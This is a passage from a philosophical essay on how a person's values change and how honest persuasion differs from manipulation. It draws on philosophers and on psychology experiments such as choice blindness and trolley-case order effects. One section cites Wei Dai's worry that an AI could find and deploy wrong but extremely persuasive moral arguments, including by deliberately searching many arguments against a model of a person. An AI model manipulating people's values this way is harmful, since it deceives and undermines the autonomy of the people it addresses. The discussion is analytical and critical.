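Paul's examples tend to involve a choice that suddenly makes someone a different person. Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a slower process in which a person works to acquire a value they only partly grasp. Someone who gets little from fine cooking may still suspect that it is worth appreciating, and keep tasting and asking questions until they can enjoy it for its own sake. In words that Ammann quotes, the aspirant acts on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good".

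Callard calls an aspirant's reasons proleptic, or anticipatory, because the aspirant acts for the sake of a value she doesn't fully have yet. Suppose Ana takes up the Stoic's evening exercise of going over what upset her that day and asking whether she could have controlled it. If she does it to sleep better, it is a means to something she already wants. If she does it because she already values Stoic calm, she isn't aspiring to that value. An aspirant does it because she has glimpsed something in the Stoic's life that she can't yet put into words, and she expects to understand it better as she goes on.

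This makes value change look less like something that merely happens to people. Unlike someone who has become a vampire, Ana can notice after two months that the exercise is making her colder towards her friends, and stop.

Aspiration has limits as a guide, though. It takes years, and Ana cannot aspire to be an egoist and a Stoic at once. She also needs some glimpse of the value before she starts, and a visitor drawn at random may not give her one. And people can aspire to bad things. A recruit to a violent gang may be ashamed of his squeamishness and work hard to lose it, guided by a dim sense of something admirable in the older members. His effort has the same structure as Ana's. Callard's account explains how someone can come to a new value through their own reasoned effort, but it doesn't imply that every value reached this way is worth having.

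### Hearing an adherent instead

Ana has had a few weeks of conversation with each adherent. How much she has missed depends on what she was trying to learn.

For many purposes, testimony works well. Sobel points out that people ask locals who share their tastes which restaurants are good, and that it would be odd to refuse this advice as a threat to one's own desires. The advice is useful because the locals like the same kind of food as the visitor. Similarly, a Stoic who was anxious in the same way as Ana can tell her much more about what the exercises do than one who was born calm.

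Some reasons for holding a value are harder to convey to another person. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence allows but does not require. The informed self would like the ordinary self to convert too, but the ordinary self would be unreasonable to do so on the informed self's word alone. Shemmer concludes that what the informed self can reasonably want for the ordinary self depends on what it could reliably convey. The same limit applies to what adherents can convey to Ana. If the defender of tradition tells her that thirty years of Sunday lunches have shown him something he can't explain, he may be telling the truth, and she may still be right not to reorganize her life around it.

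People who have switched value systems are the closest Ana can get to Mill's judges. Most adherents have lived by only one system, so they can't compare it with another from experience. A hedonist who used to be a Stoic can, but he remembers his Stoic years from a hedonist's point of view, much as Ana+ looked back after the amnesia, and he may have left because Stoicism suited him unusually badly. Ana should look for converts in both directions. She can be fairly confident that the Stoic exercises make people less angry if former Stoics and former hedonists agree that they do, but she learns very little if each group says its old life was shallow.

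The adherent who puts suffering first is the hardest case. Ana has never been in agony, and no conversation can give her more than a faint idea of it. Someone with a kidney stone may feel that no amount of ordinary happiness could be worth another hour of the pain, but a month later may risk a second stone to keep eating the food that causes them. The adherent will say that the patient knew best during the pain and has since forgotten what it was like. The hedonist will say that severe pain stops people from weighing anything else. Both are choosing which of the patient's judgments to trust, and Ana would still have to make that choice if she had the kidney stone herself.

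## Telling persuasion from manipulation

Ana could fully understand a value system and still hold it only because somebody manipulated her. She would then have less reason to trust the change in her values, so she needs a way to tell manipulation from honest persuasion.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Irving has failed to change Tonya's mind with reasons and considers other methods. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, do her a small favour so that she feels obliged, make her doubt her own judgment, or sulk until she gives in. Most people would call all of these manipulation, though it is hard to say what they have in common.

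Philosophers who look for a common feature usually want to explain what is wrong with manipulating people, and they disagree about that too. Cohen (2025), for example, argues that manipulation is often but not inherently morally bad. Whether or not an adherent treated her badly, Ana still has to decide whether to keep the values she came away with.

### Five accounts of manipulation

On one account, manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. In the popular picture of subliminal advertising, a message to drink Coke flashes past too quickly to notice, and the audience buys Coke. That fits the account well, but none of Irving's tactics does, because Tonya can think about the favour and the sulking before she decides. If we broaden the account to cover every non-rational influence, it includes too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may give a smoker no new information, and applying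 the Golden Rule means imagining being on the receiving end of what you are about to do, but few people would call either manipulative. A day on the malaria ward would move Ana in much the same way.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally exploits weak points in how someone makes decisions, and the target does not notice and could not easily find out. This explains why people who discover it afterwards feel played.

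Guilt trips are a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill describes a father, Mike, who thinks his daughter Janice should save her money instead of going on holiday to Brazil. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice may know what he is doing and still cancel the trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator is trying to hide the strategy and failing. They argue that once people know about an influence, it becomes one more thing to take into account when deciding. This reply works better for a salesman who fails to hide his tactics than for a father whose daughter has seen him use guilt for thirty years, because the father may not be trying to hide it.

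Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, tricks Othello into a false belief about his wife and then into an irrational rage.

Noggle's account explains why Mike's guilt trip about Brazil differs from another of Barnhill's cases, in which Janice has embezzled money and Mike tells her all weekend that she did wrong. She feels guilty and returns the money. Mike thinks this guilt is appropriate, whereas he knows that the guilt about Brazil is excessive. The account also allows honest appeals to emotion. Noggle thinks that someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight is offering a kind of counsel.

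In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk objects that some manipulators are not trying to cause faulty attitudes. Mark, a horrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats her lunch. He wants her to eat, and does not need her to believe or feel anything mistaken. A school cafeteria manager who places the healthy food where pupils will pick it wants them to choose well. In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle still argues that all ordinary manipulation induces mistakes, and he counts nagging and emotional blackmail as ordinary manipulation.

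Mark's threat is the strongest example in favor of a fourth account, which treats manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion. A doctor puts this kind of pressure on a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. But Iago deceives Othello without making him worse off for refusing anything, so most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation. Barnhill's cases cast doubt on whether it is manipulation at all. If a stranger at a clearance sale grabs the same coat as you and glares until you let go, she would say that he has intimidated you, which she distinguishes from manipulation.

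Klenk's own account is about what manipulators fail to care about. An honest persuader wants the listener to see reasons and picks a method for that purpose, but a manipulator picks whatever works. In simplified form, Klenk sets two conditions for honest influence:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the listener, the speaker would have chosen another.
2. The method the speaker chooses does reveal reasons to the listener.

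Someone who breaks either condition is manipulating. Klenk's example is a politician who notices that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office without caring about it. Voters do learn reasons to protect the environment, but the politician would have used another method if it had won more votes.

Flirting is a problem for this account. Barnhill thinks that asking someone on a date flirtatiously need not be manipulative, although the person asking is hardly trying to reveal reasons. Klenk accepts that lovers manipulate each other but says this can be legitimate. But if harmless flirting counts as manipulation, Ana learns less than she might have hoped from hearing that an adherent manipulated her.

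The philosopher Felicia Ackerman suspects that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation, and Barnhill finds this view tempting. Ana does not have to settle the definition to use the accounts as a list of things that might have gone wrong.

### Manipulating people with good arguments

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives examples in which manipulators use only sound arguments.

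In one case, Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques reflects carefully, accepts the arguments and kills himself, as James intended. James does not lie to him or impair his thinking.

One could reply that James exploited Jacques's mistaken belief that he had no reason to live without God. Gorin therefore adds a case that involves no mistake. Somebody plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, they spend that time giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and true information, but they have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. If you later read about the plan in their journal, you could reasonably conclude that they had been manipulating you, even though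 everything they told you was true and you had good reason to trust them.

According to Gorin, manipulators care whether a reason will have the effect they want, and good reasons often do. Mitchell and Douglas (2024) likewise argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that persuading someone rationally can itself be wrong to some extent.

Suppose Ana discovers that the Stoic earns a commission on everyone who enrols in a Stoic course. He may have manipulated her, but his motives don't affect the strength of his argument that health is not a real good. The commission gives her a reason to look for objections he left out and to discount whatever she took on his word, such as his report that the exercises cured his insomnia. It doesn't give her a reason to reject an argument she has checked for herself.

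### Disagreeing about which attitudes are faulty

Barnhill compares two people who bake cookies for the smell. One wants visitors to make an offer on a house, and the other works in a bakery and wants passers-by to buy cookies. She thinks only the first is manipulating anyone. This seems right because everyone agrees that the smell of cookies is a poor reason to buy a house but a good reason to buy a cookie.

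Ana and her adherents do not have this kind of agreement about values. Suppose the egoist teaches her to walk past a collecting tin without feeling guilty. He thinks he has freed her from an unwarranted emotion. He has dulled an appropriate emotion if we judge by the values she began with, but has done her a favour if we judge by the values she holds at the end of his visit.

Noggle (1996) judges the resulting attitude by the influencer's own standards, so an adherent who sincerely believes in the values he teaches Ana is not tricking her, however crude his methods. Other philosophers prefer objective standards. But Ana would then have to know which values were correct before she could tell who had manipulated her, and she is listening to the adherents because she doesn't know.

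Barnhill proposes a further condition for manipulation, that the influence makes people fall short of the ideals in ways that typically go against their self-interest. She adds it because of an invented case in which an adviser tells George W. Bush that approving tough policies, including an invasion, will get him re-elected. The adviser stokes excessive self-interest, but Barnhill thinks this looks more like information and advice than manipulation. She may be right about how people use the word. But her condition would be a biased test for Ana, because an egoist who made Ana too selfish usually wouldn't count as manipulating her, while a preacher who made her too generous might.

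Klenk's second condition has a similar problem, because it requires the method to reveal reasons. If a stranger's pain gives Ana a reason to act, a photograph of a child with malaria reveals one. The egoist denies that a stranger's pain gives her a reason, so he would call the photograph a distraction. *Rethinking Manipulation*, a later statement of Klenk's view, emphasizes whether the speaker chose the method in order to reveal reasons. This avoids having to say which reasons are real. But it seems to imply that a zealot isn't manipulating his recruits if he keeps them awake for three nights because he believes exhaustion helps people see the truth.

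People have the same kind of dispute about sad films. According to Barnhill, those who call a film manipulative think it makes viewers sadder than its events warrant, while its defenders think viewers feel the right amount of sadness. Both sides can agree about exactly how the film's music affects viewers.

### Methods that would work for any conclusion

Ana might do better to examine how a change came about without first deciding which values are right. Carlsmith discusses one such test, for which he thanks Carl Shulman. A process is suspect if its persuasion is content-independent, meaning it would have worked equally well for a different or opposite conclusion.

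One could test a fiery orator by dividing listeners into two groups at random. He tells the first group that family comes first and the second that everyone counts equally. Then compare

p₁ = the share of the first group who come to put family first

p₂ = the share of the second group who come to count everyone equally

If p₁ is 70% and p₂ is 68%, the orator's skill probably explains most of the persuasion. If they are 60% and 10%, the content makes a difference, either because the case for family is better or because the audience already leaned toward family.

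A moral realist can object that a content-independent method persuades people of false values as readily as true ones. Carlsmith points out that we can't make this objection if there is no independent truth about value. An idealizing subjectivist might say instead that the orator could have produced either attitude in Ana, so the one he produced is little evidence of what she would value under better conditions.

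Carlsmith notes two weaknesses in the test. People become attached to whatever home town and family they grow up with. If the hospital had sent Ana home with different parents, she would probably love them instead, but hardly anyone would tell her to love her actual parents less because of this. One possible reason is that loving them does not require her to think they are better than other parents. If she also believed that her family's customs were the wisest in the world, learning that she would have believed this of any family's customs would give her good reason to doubt it. Content-independence may therefore count against judgments of merit more than against attachments.

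The test's other weakness is that some harmful messages work only through their content. The egoist novel might convert most of its readers, while a novel by the same author about a generous hero would not move them. The egoist novel would then pass the test even if it is a kind of brainwashing.

### Arguments chosen because they persuade

Wei Dai, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks human values probably have weak points like those of machine-learning systems, which can fail badly on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make them fail). Even an AI that was sincerely trying to help people might come up with moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive, and an AI working for someone else might look for such arguments on purpose. Dai also thinks it is easier to manipulate people's values than to defend them. A manipulator can check whether the target has accepted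 the new values, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and it is unclear how to do that.

A simple calculation shows why searching is so powerful. Suppose each bad argument for egoism has one chance in a thousand of convincing Ana, independently of the others. If somebody can try out n of them on a very accurate model of her, the chance that at least one works is

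P(at least one works) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each argument has an independent 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63% with 1,000 arguments and over 99% with 5,000. The persuader then shows Ana only an argument that worked.

That argument might be useless for defending any other view, so it would pass the test of content-independence. But a search of the same size might well have found a convincing argument for the opposite view. Ana can therefore apply the test to the search as well as to the argument. This would catch some of the harmful messages that work through their content, but not a novel written in good faith that happens to convert people.

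Persuaders can run a slower search without AI. A preacher who drops the stories that bore the congregation and keeps the ones that make them cry will have a very moving set after twenty years. The random draw does not protect Ana from this, since each adherent may use arguments that survived because they worked on earlier listeners.

One reader replied to Dai that people can reason explicitly, and should be able to notice when they face something like an adversarial example. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But both can be wrong in the same direction, especially when someone wants to believe the conclusion. A person can also be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Ana's intuitions would be a poor check on the egoist's arguments if she were already tired of giving her money away.

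Another reader asked how a person's values could be mistaken when there was nothing else to compare them with. Dai had no definitive answer, but thought some values seem more arbitrary than others. A value with a deep philosophical justification seems less arbitrary than one that somebody acquired because a cosmic ray hit their brain. Most people would agree, but it is harder to tell whether a value is arbitrary when Ana acquired it from a clever argument that she cannot fault.

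### Keeping the power to stop

Ammann asks how far people determine a change of values for themselves, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening. She calls a change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new values are good.

In her main examples, two people come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something. He listens attentively for several weeks, free to give up at any point, and eventually loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to instil that love in its members. Both end up valuing the same thing, so the merits of jazz cannot explain the difference between the two cases.

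Ammann also describes Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation system keeps supplying videos about it. Nobody forces Finley to watch. But Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, the company's profits shape what the system recommends, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. Ammann thinks this change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and offers self-determination as only the beginning of an account of legitimacy.

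A commenter objected that being able to stop is not always necessary. Crossing a hanging bridge may be worthwhile even if stopping in the middle would be dangerous. Similarly, a change of values might be acceptable even if the person can't turn back, as long as they approve of it now and would still approve after learning and reflecting more. Ammann found this appealing, but doubted that each person has a single ideal self whose approval would decide the question, or that anyone could know in practice what such a self would accept. She also admitted that her standard would generally forbid pressing a button that magically turned everyone in the world against war.

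Applied strictly, the self-determination test would have the awkward result of making Ana's new values look more legitimate than her original ones. If her mother taught her at the age of five to care about strangers, Ana had very little power to stop or redirect the lesson. She has much more control over what she learns from the Stoic. Ammann wants to examine parenting and education in later work, and any full account will need to explain why ordinary upbringing differs from what the cult did to Elsa.

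Having control does not guarantee safety from manipulation either. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be fully autonomous and still be manipulated. Ana could talk to the hedonist at her own kitchen table, free to end the conversation whenever she liked, and he could still mislead her by leaving out an objection she didn't know about.

### Explaining the method to the listener

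Another test is to tell Ana how somebody influenced her and see whether the change lasts. This fits what the philosopher Alan Strudler suggests in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that you manipulate people when you change their behaviour through a chain of events that works only because they are unaware of it.

Susser and colleagues give the example of someone who gets their partner to clean the house by pretending that the partner's mother is coming to visit. If the person admits the pretense, the partner no longer has that reason to clean. But if a friend shows Ana good evidence that bed nets save lives and admits to hoping that it will make her donate, the evidence is still as good as it was before.

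Janice understands how her father is guilt-tripping her and gives in anyway, which shows that a change can survive disclosure and still result from manipulation. Disclosure can also spoil influences that seem harmless. A teacher's praise may give a nervous piano pupil confidence only while the pupil doesn't think of it as a teaching technique, and the pupil may then come to love the piano for its own sake.

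The timing of the explanation also matters. If a cult explains its methods only after converting someone, the convert may thank it for using them, but by then the cult has shaped the standards the convert is judging by. Before the visit begins, Ana should therefore ask how an adherent intends to influence her, and she should ask again before she adopts the new values.

### Three of Ana's encounters

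Ana can apply these tests to three things that happened to her.

The defender of tradition took her to his church. The preacher spoke about honouring one's father and mother, the choir sang a slow hymn, and she went home in tears, determined to spend her donation on her parents.

The hedonist asked her to judge eight imaginary cases, and in all eight the hedonist answer seemed right to her. He described each case accurately. But he knew forty such cases, and in sixteen of them hedonism conflicts with what most people think. One of the sixteen is about a woman who never finds out that her husband is unfaithful, which would have reminded Ana of her friend. If he had picked eight of the forty at random, the chance of getting only cases that favour hedonism would have been

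(24 × 23 × … × 17) / (40 × 39 × … × 33) ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. Because he picked them himself, he could be sure of it.

The Stoic invited Ana to spend a month in a house of Stoics. They cooked together, talked through their day every evening, and admired whoever had stayed calmest. By the fourth week she no longer thought illness was a real evil, though she couldn't remember any argument that had convinced her.

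The choir would have sung just as movingly a week later, after a sermon on the Good Samaritan, and Ana might have gone home determined to help strangers. The preacher's words about parents would not have made her want to do that. The hedonist's eight cases support only hedonism, but a critic could just as easily have picked eight of the other sixteen. A month with friendly hedonists would probably have changed her as much as the month with the Stoics did.

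She had a different amount of control in each case. She could have left the church, though few people leave during a hymn. She could have interrupted the hedonist at any time or taken a week to think. She could also have left the Stoics, but by the fourth week she was eating every meal and spending every evening with them, which made leaving much harder than at the start.

If somebody told her the hymn was there to move her, she would probably still cry, since she could already hear that it was. Her resolution might not last once she thought about how much of it came from the music. An explanation would weaken the hedonist's argument most, because she would think of her friend as soon as he mentioned the cases he had left out. Telling her that people absorb the values of those they live with would make little difference to what she learned from the Stoics, because she already knew that when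 she moved in.

| Test | Sermon with music | Selective argument | Month with the Stoics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it have worked for the opposite view? | The music would, but not the words | The method of selection would, but not the eight cases | Probably |
| Could she have stopped or redirected it? | Yes, with some awkwardness | Yes | Easily at first, but less so each week |
| Would the change survive an explanation? | The tears would, and the resolution might | Probably not | Mostly |

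The selective argument does best on control and worst on disclosure, and the month with the Stoics does the reverse. The tests detect different problems, so Ana would gain nothing by counting passes and failures, but she can deal with each problem separately. She can read the sermon at home on an ordinary evening, without the choir. If she still wants to put her parents first, she has little reason to worry about the hymn's influence. She can also ask a critic of hedonism for eight more cases, and spend a month away from the Stoics before deciding whether illness is a real evil.

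## How people change and defend moral views

Ana's tests for manipulation assume that she remembers what she thought before a visit and knows what changed her mind. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about both. But most of their experiments measured something smaller than a change in values, such as an answer on a survey or a judgment about one imaginary case, and this limits what Ana can learn from them.

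### Defending an answer one never gave

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) describe a trick they played on 160 people walking through a park. Each person rated twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated current issues, such as whether large-scale government surveillance of e-mail should be forbidden.

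The survey was on a clipboard, and some of its statements were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper that covered reversed versions on the first page. When people folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and came off, leaving their original ratings next to the reversed statements. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked each person to read three answers aloud and explain them, including two that had been reversed.

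People missed about half of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one. They missed fewer when their opinions were strong, but still missed nearly a third when they had originally answered 1 or 9. Those who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else. Three raters judged transcripts of the explanations without knowing what each person had first answered. They agreed unanimously that 53% of the participants had clearly argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

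Suppose Ana writes that a stranger's illness matters as much as her brother's, and someone later shows her a form on which she seems to have written the opposite. She might well defend the opposite view, with reasons that sound like her own. So if she later becomes a Stoic and can fluently explain why, her explanation is weak evidence that those reasons changed her mind.

The trick has worked on other subjects too. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), people answering a political survey during a Swedish election campaign noticed at most 22% of the altered answers. For *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues approached 136 people at the first presidential debate of 2016 and on the streets of New York, and secretly moved most of their ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump towards the middle. When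 asked to explain the moderate answers, 94% accepted and justified them. *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which many people justified the reverse of their own answers about life after death and whether religion is a force for good. Religious people noticed the changes about as often as atheists did.

Perhaps some of these people noticed and were too polite or puzzled to say so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* tests this possibility with 64 people who judged photographs or faces. In the first of its two experiments, 41 people picked the more beautiful of two photographs, and the computer sometimes showed them the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time, and 92% counting those they identified afterwards. Their pupils also widened at swaps they did not mention, as pupils do when people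 are surprised. Ten people never spoke up, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) gives a good reason to distrust the exact percentages in this research, but it may not explain the results of the moral surveys. Hall and colleagues also questioned people afterwards and counted any suspicion they then reported as a detection, yet people still missed about half of the reversals. The possibility that people noticed the reversals without saying so also fails to explain why their opinions later shifted.

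In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) analysed changes in the political attitudes of 140 people at Lund University. Participants rated twelve political proposals on a tablet by marking a line from 0 to 100. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half of the participants only read out their position, and the rest also gave reasons for it. Everyone rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and once more after about a week.

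Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. A week later, 41% of the accepted ones were still on the other side of the midpoint from where they had started, compared with 12% of the answers that the tablet had left alone. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because people tended to accept alterations to answers they had been less sure of, and those answers may have been more likely to drift anyway. A fairer comparison includes the alterations that people caught, since the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. On that comparison, the average shift towards the false answer was

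a few minutes later: 12.8 points

a week later: 12.8 − 8.2 = 4.6 points

on the 100-point line. So the trick had a lasting effect, but a fairly small one on average.

Giving reasons made the immediate effect larger. Accepted answers moved about 17 points further than corrected ones among people who only read out their position, and about 26 points further among people who also argued for it. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the main findings. People in that experiment who did well on a short test of analytical thinking caught more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

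Older experiments seemed to support the idea that people talk themselves into views they have argued for. Participants wrote essays against their own opinions and then moved towards what they had written, supposedly to avoid the discomfort of inconsistency. This evidence now looks weaker. Vaidis et al. (2024) carried out a registered replication, in which researchers fix their methods before collecting data. In a commentary, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) conclude that the replication and the earlier literature raise substantial concerns about the method's reliability.

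The proposals in the Lund experiments were about policy, for example whether the Swedish state should take schools back from local councils. Somebody could change their mind about that and still want the same things for children, so the experiments don't show that anyone's ultimate goals changed. They do give Ana a reason to write down what she values, and why, before the first visit. She should also be careful if the egoist suggests that she argue his side for an evening as an exercise.

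### Trained philosophers and the order of cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people read moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, even though moral philosophers spend years examining their judgments.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for conditions under which philosophers would resist the effect. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, somebody can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, somebody can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it. In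 Drop, somebody can instead use a lever to open a trapdoor under the victim.

Most people think Push is worse than Switch, but their opinion of Switch is easier to change. When Switch came first, 24% of participants rated the two equally, compared with 45% when Push came first, mainly because they then judged Switch more harshly. The order had about the same effect on philosophers as on other academics.

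To try to reduce the order effect, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think of arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. It affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem no less than the others. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% gave the two cases they saw equal ratings when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. That change is bigger than among the other philosophers, but with only 99 specialists, the difference may be due to chance.

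The wording also affected how participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save all or none of them. When the options mentioned how many would die, 79% of philosophers preferred the gamble, compared with 32% when the same options mentioned how many would be saved.

There is weaker evidence that such influences reach people's principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. In 2015 the figures were 59% when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, so the earlier effect did not reappear. But the later study differed from the earlier one in several ways. Only 66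 philosophers both took part under conditions close to the original and did not already know of such research, which is too few to settle the matter.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman allow that some of these shifts could be rational. Reading Push first might, for instance, help someone notice that Switch also involves killing one person to save five. But someone who reads Switch first ends up with the same information, so it is odd that they reach a different conclusion.

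This applies most directly to the hedonist, who argued from eight imaginary cases. Ana could go through them again in a different order a week later and see which judgments change. Even when Push came first, more than half of the participants still rated the two cases differently, so the result does not show that a clever sequence of cases could make her believe anything. Everyone answered in a single sitting, so the experiment cannot show whether the order of five visits lasting several weeks each would matter as much.

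### When arguments move people

*Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (Stanley and colleagues, 2018) asked people to decide what to do in moral dilemmas and then gave them reasons for and against each choice. Few people reversed their decisions, and participants tended to think better of the reasons that supported what they had already decided. This is compatible with the finding that a change of order can easily move people, because someone who would resist an argument they recognize as opposition may still adjust a judgment when nobody seems to be arguing with them.

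Resistance also depends on the subject. *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence* describes 40 people who lay in a brain scanner while reading challenges to their beliefs. On the rating scale, their belief in non-political statements fell by an average of 1.28 points, but their belief in political ones fell by only 0.31. Much of both declines remained in a questionnaire about seven weeks later, when non-political beliefs were still 0.75 points weaker than at the start and political beliefs 0.20 points weaker.

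Reasons sometimes change behaviour as well. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer randomly assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. Campus dining card records showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and did not fall in the second.

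This is closer to Ana's situation than the trick surveys are, because the students knew they were hearing arguments and had time to discuss them. But the records of what they ate for lunch don't show what kind of change took place. A student who already hated cruelty could have learned how farms keep chickens and stopped buying chicken without valuing anything new. The class might also have convinced some students that animals matter in themselves.

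In a 2016 study, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers to talk to voters in Miami for about ten minutes each. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to relate this to the experience of transgender people. Prejudice against transgender people fell and was still lower three months later. These voters probably changed without adopting a new value. They already knew how unpleasant it was to be judged unfairly, and the conversation connected this to people they had not thought about in that way.

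*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) looked for this kind of connection in discussions on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards the commenter a "delta". Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh used a language model to rate which of 19 values each side expressed, such as achievement, tradition or concern for everyone's welfare, and then measured how far apart the two sides' values were.

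In 135 posts and their discussions, the distance between the values in the original post and in the commenter's first reply did not predict who would succeed. The distance over the whole conversation did. The model they fitted has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − 0.38 · m

where p is the chance of a delta and m is the distance in standard deviations. If a commenter would otherwise have a 30% chance of success, being one standard deviation further apart lowers it to about 23%. A separate analysis of 704 commenters found that they also did slightly better with people whose values were already close to those they usually expressed. There the same difference would lower a 30% chance to about 28%.

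Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh suggest that successful commenters gradually put more emphasis on what the other person cares about. That is plausible, but the agreement in what the two people emphasize may be partly a result of the persuasion. The measure covers everything both people wrote in the conversation, and someone who has just been won over is likely to write about what persuaded them. A delta also records only that someone's view on one question changed that day.

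Experiments on moral reframing give better evidence that appeals to existing values persuade people. In one that Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh cite, conservatives and moderates supported left-wing economic policies more when these were presented with appeals to patriotism, family or tradition. Few people think of arguing this way on their own, even when offered a cash prize.

A skilled adherent of a value system may appeal to a listener's existing values without thinking about it. Suppose Ana donates to strangers, and a defender of tradition tells her that strong families look after their neighbours, so anyone who cares about strangers should begin by keeping families together. Persuaded, she sends her donation to her parents instead. If she would go back to giving to strangers on learning that strong families neglect their neighbours, he has changed how she tries to help strangers, but not her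 values.

### Living among adherents

Changing a value itself generally takes longer, according to Bardi and Goodwin's *The Dual Route to Value Change*. They count a value as changed when a person rates or ranks it differently on a questionnaire, whether briefly or for good. Their paper proposes a model and reviews other people's research to support it.

In the model, something in a person's surroundings first brings a value to mind. On what Bardi and Goodwin call the automatic route, this happens without much awareness. They cite a study of Chinese people fluent in English, in which those who completed a values survey in English gave more weight to individualistic values than those who completed it in Chinese. On the effortful route, the person thinks about the value and reconsiders how much it matters. Either way, the change is normally temporary, because old habits of thought soon return.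 It lasts if the same cue or challenge keeps recurring, or occasionally if a single long discussion makes the person relate the new value to many parts of their life.

Five things may start a change in values: cues that bring a value to mind, adapting to new circumstances, identifying with a group, wanting to be consistent, and direct persuasion. Direct persuasion probably works best when a person holds the existing value weakly, or when it strengthens a value they already consider important, but it probably doesn't account for most value change. People resist when they can see that someone is trying to change something central to who they are.

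Yet people hold many values without having worked out arguments for them. Bardi and Goodwin describe experiments in which asking people to write down their reasons for a value changed how they rated it, unless they already had arguments for it. Ana has always thought it obvious that everyone counts equally. If she has never had to defend this belief, a short conversation with the egoist could shake it more than a better argument would shake a belief she has thought through. This would reflect her lack of preparation and would not show that the egoist is right.

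Research over longer periods suggests that circumstances can change people's values. In a two-year study of the general population in Australia, values changed more in people who had been through more life-changing events. In an earlier study, employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work had become more self-directed ten years later. New employees who spent time with mentors at work also changed their values. None of these people were randomly assigned to their circumstances, so other differences between them may explain part of the change, but the studies did follow the same people over time and measure values or something close to them.

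The Stoic house combined several of these influences. Ana heard the same interpretation of events every evening, wanted the others to think well of her, and had to behave calmly to fit in. On Bardi and Goodwin's model, this combination is much more likely to produce lasting change than three weeks of argument at her kitchen table.

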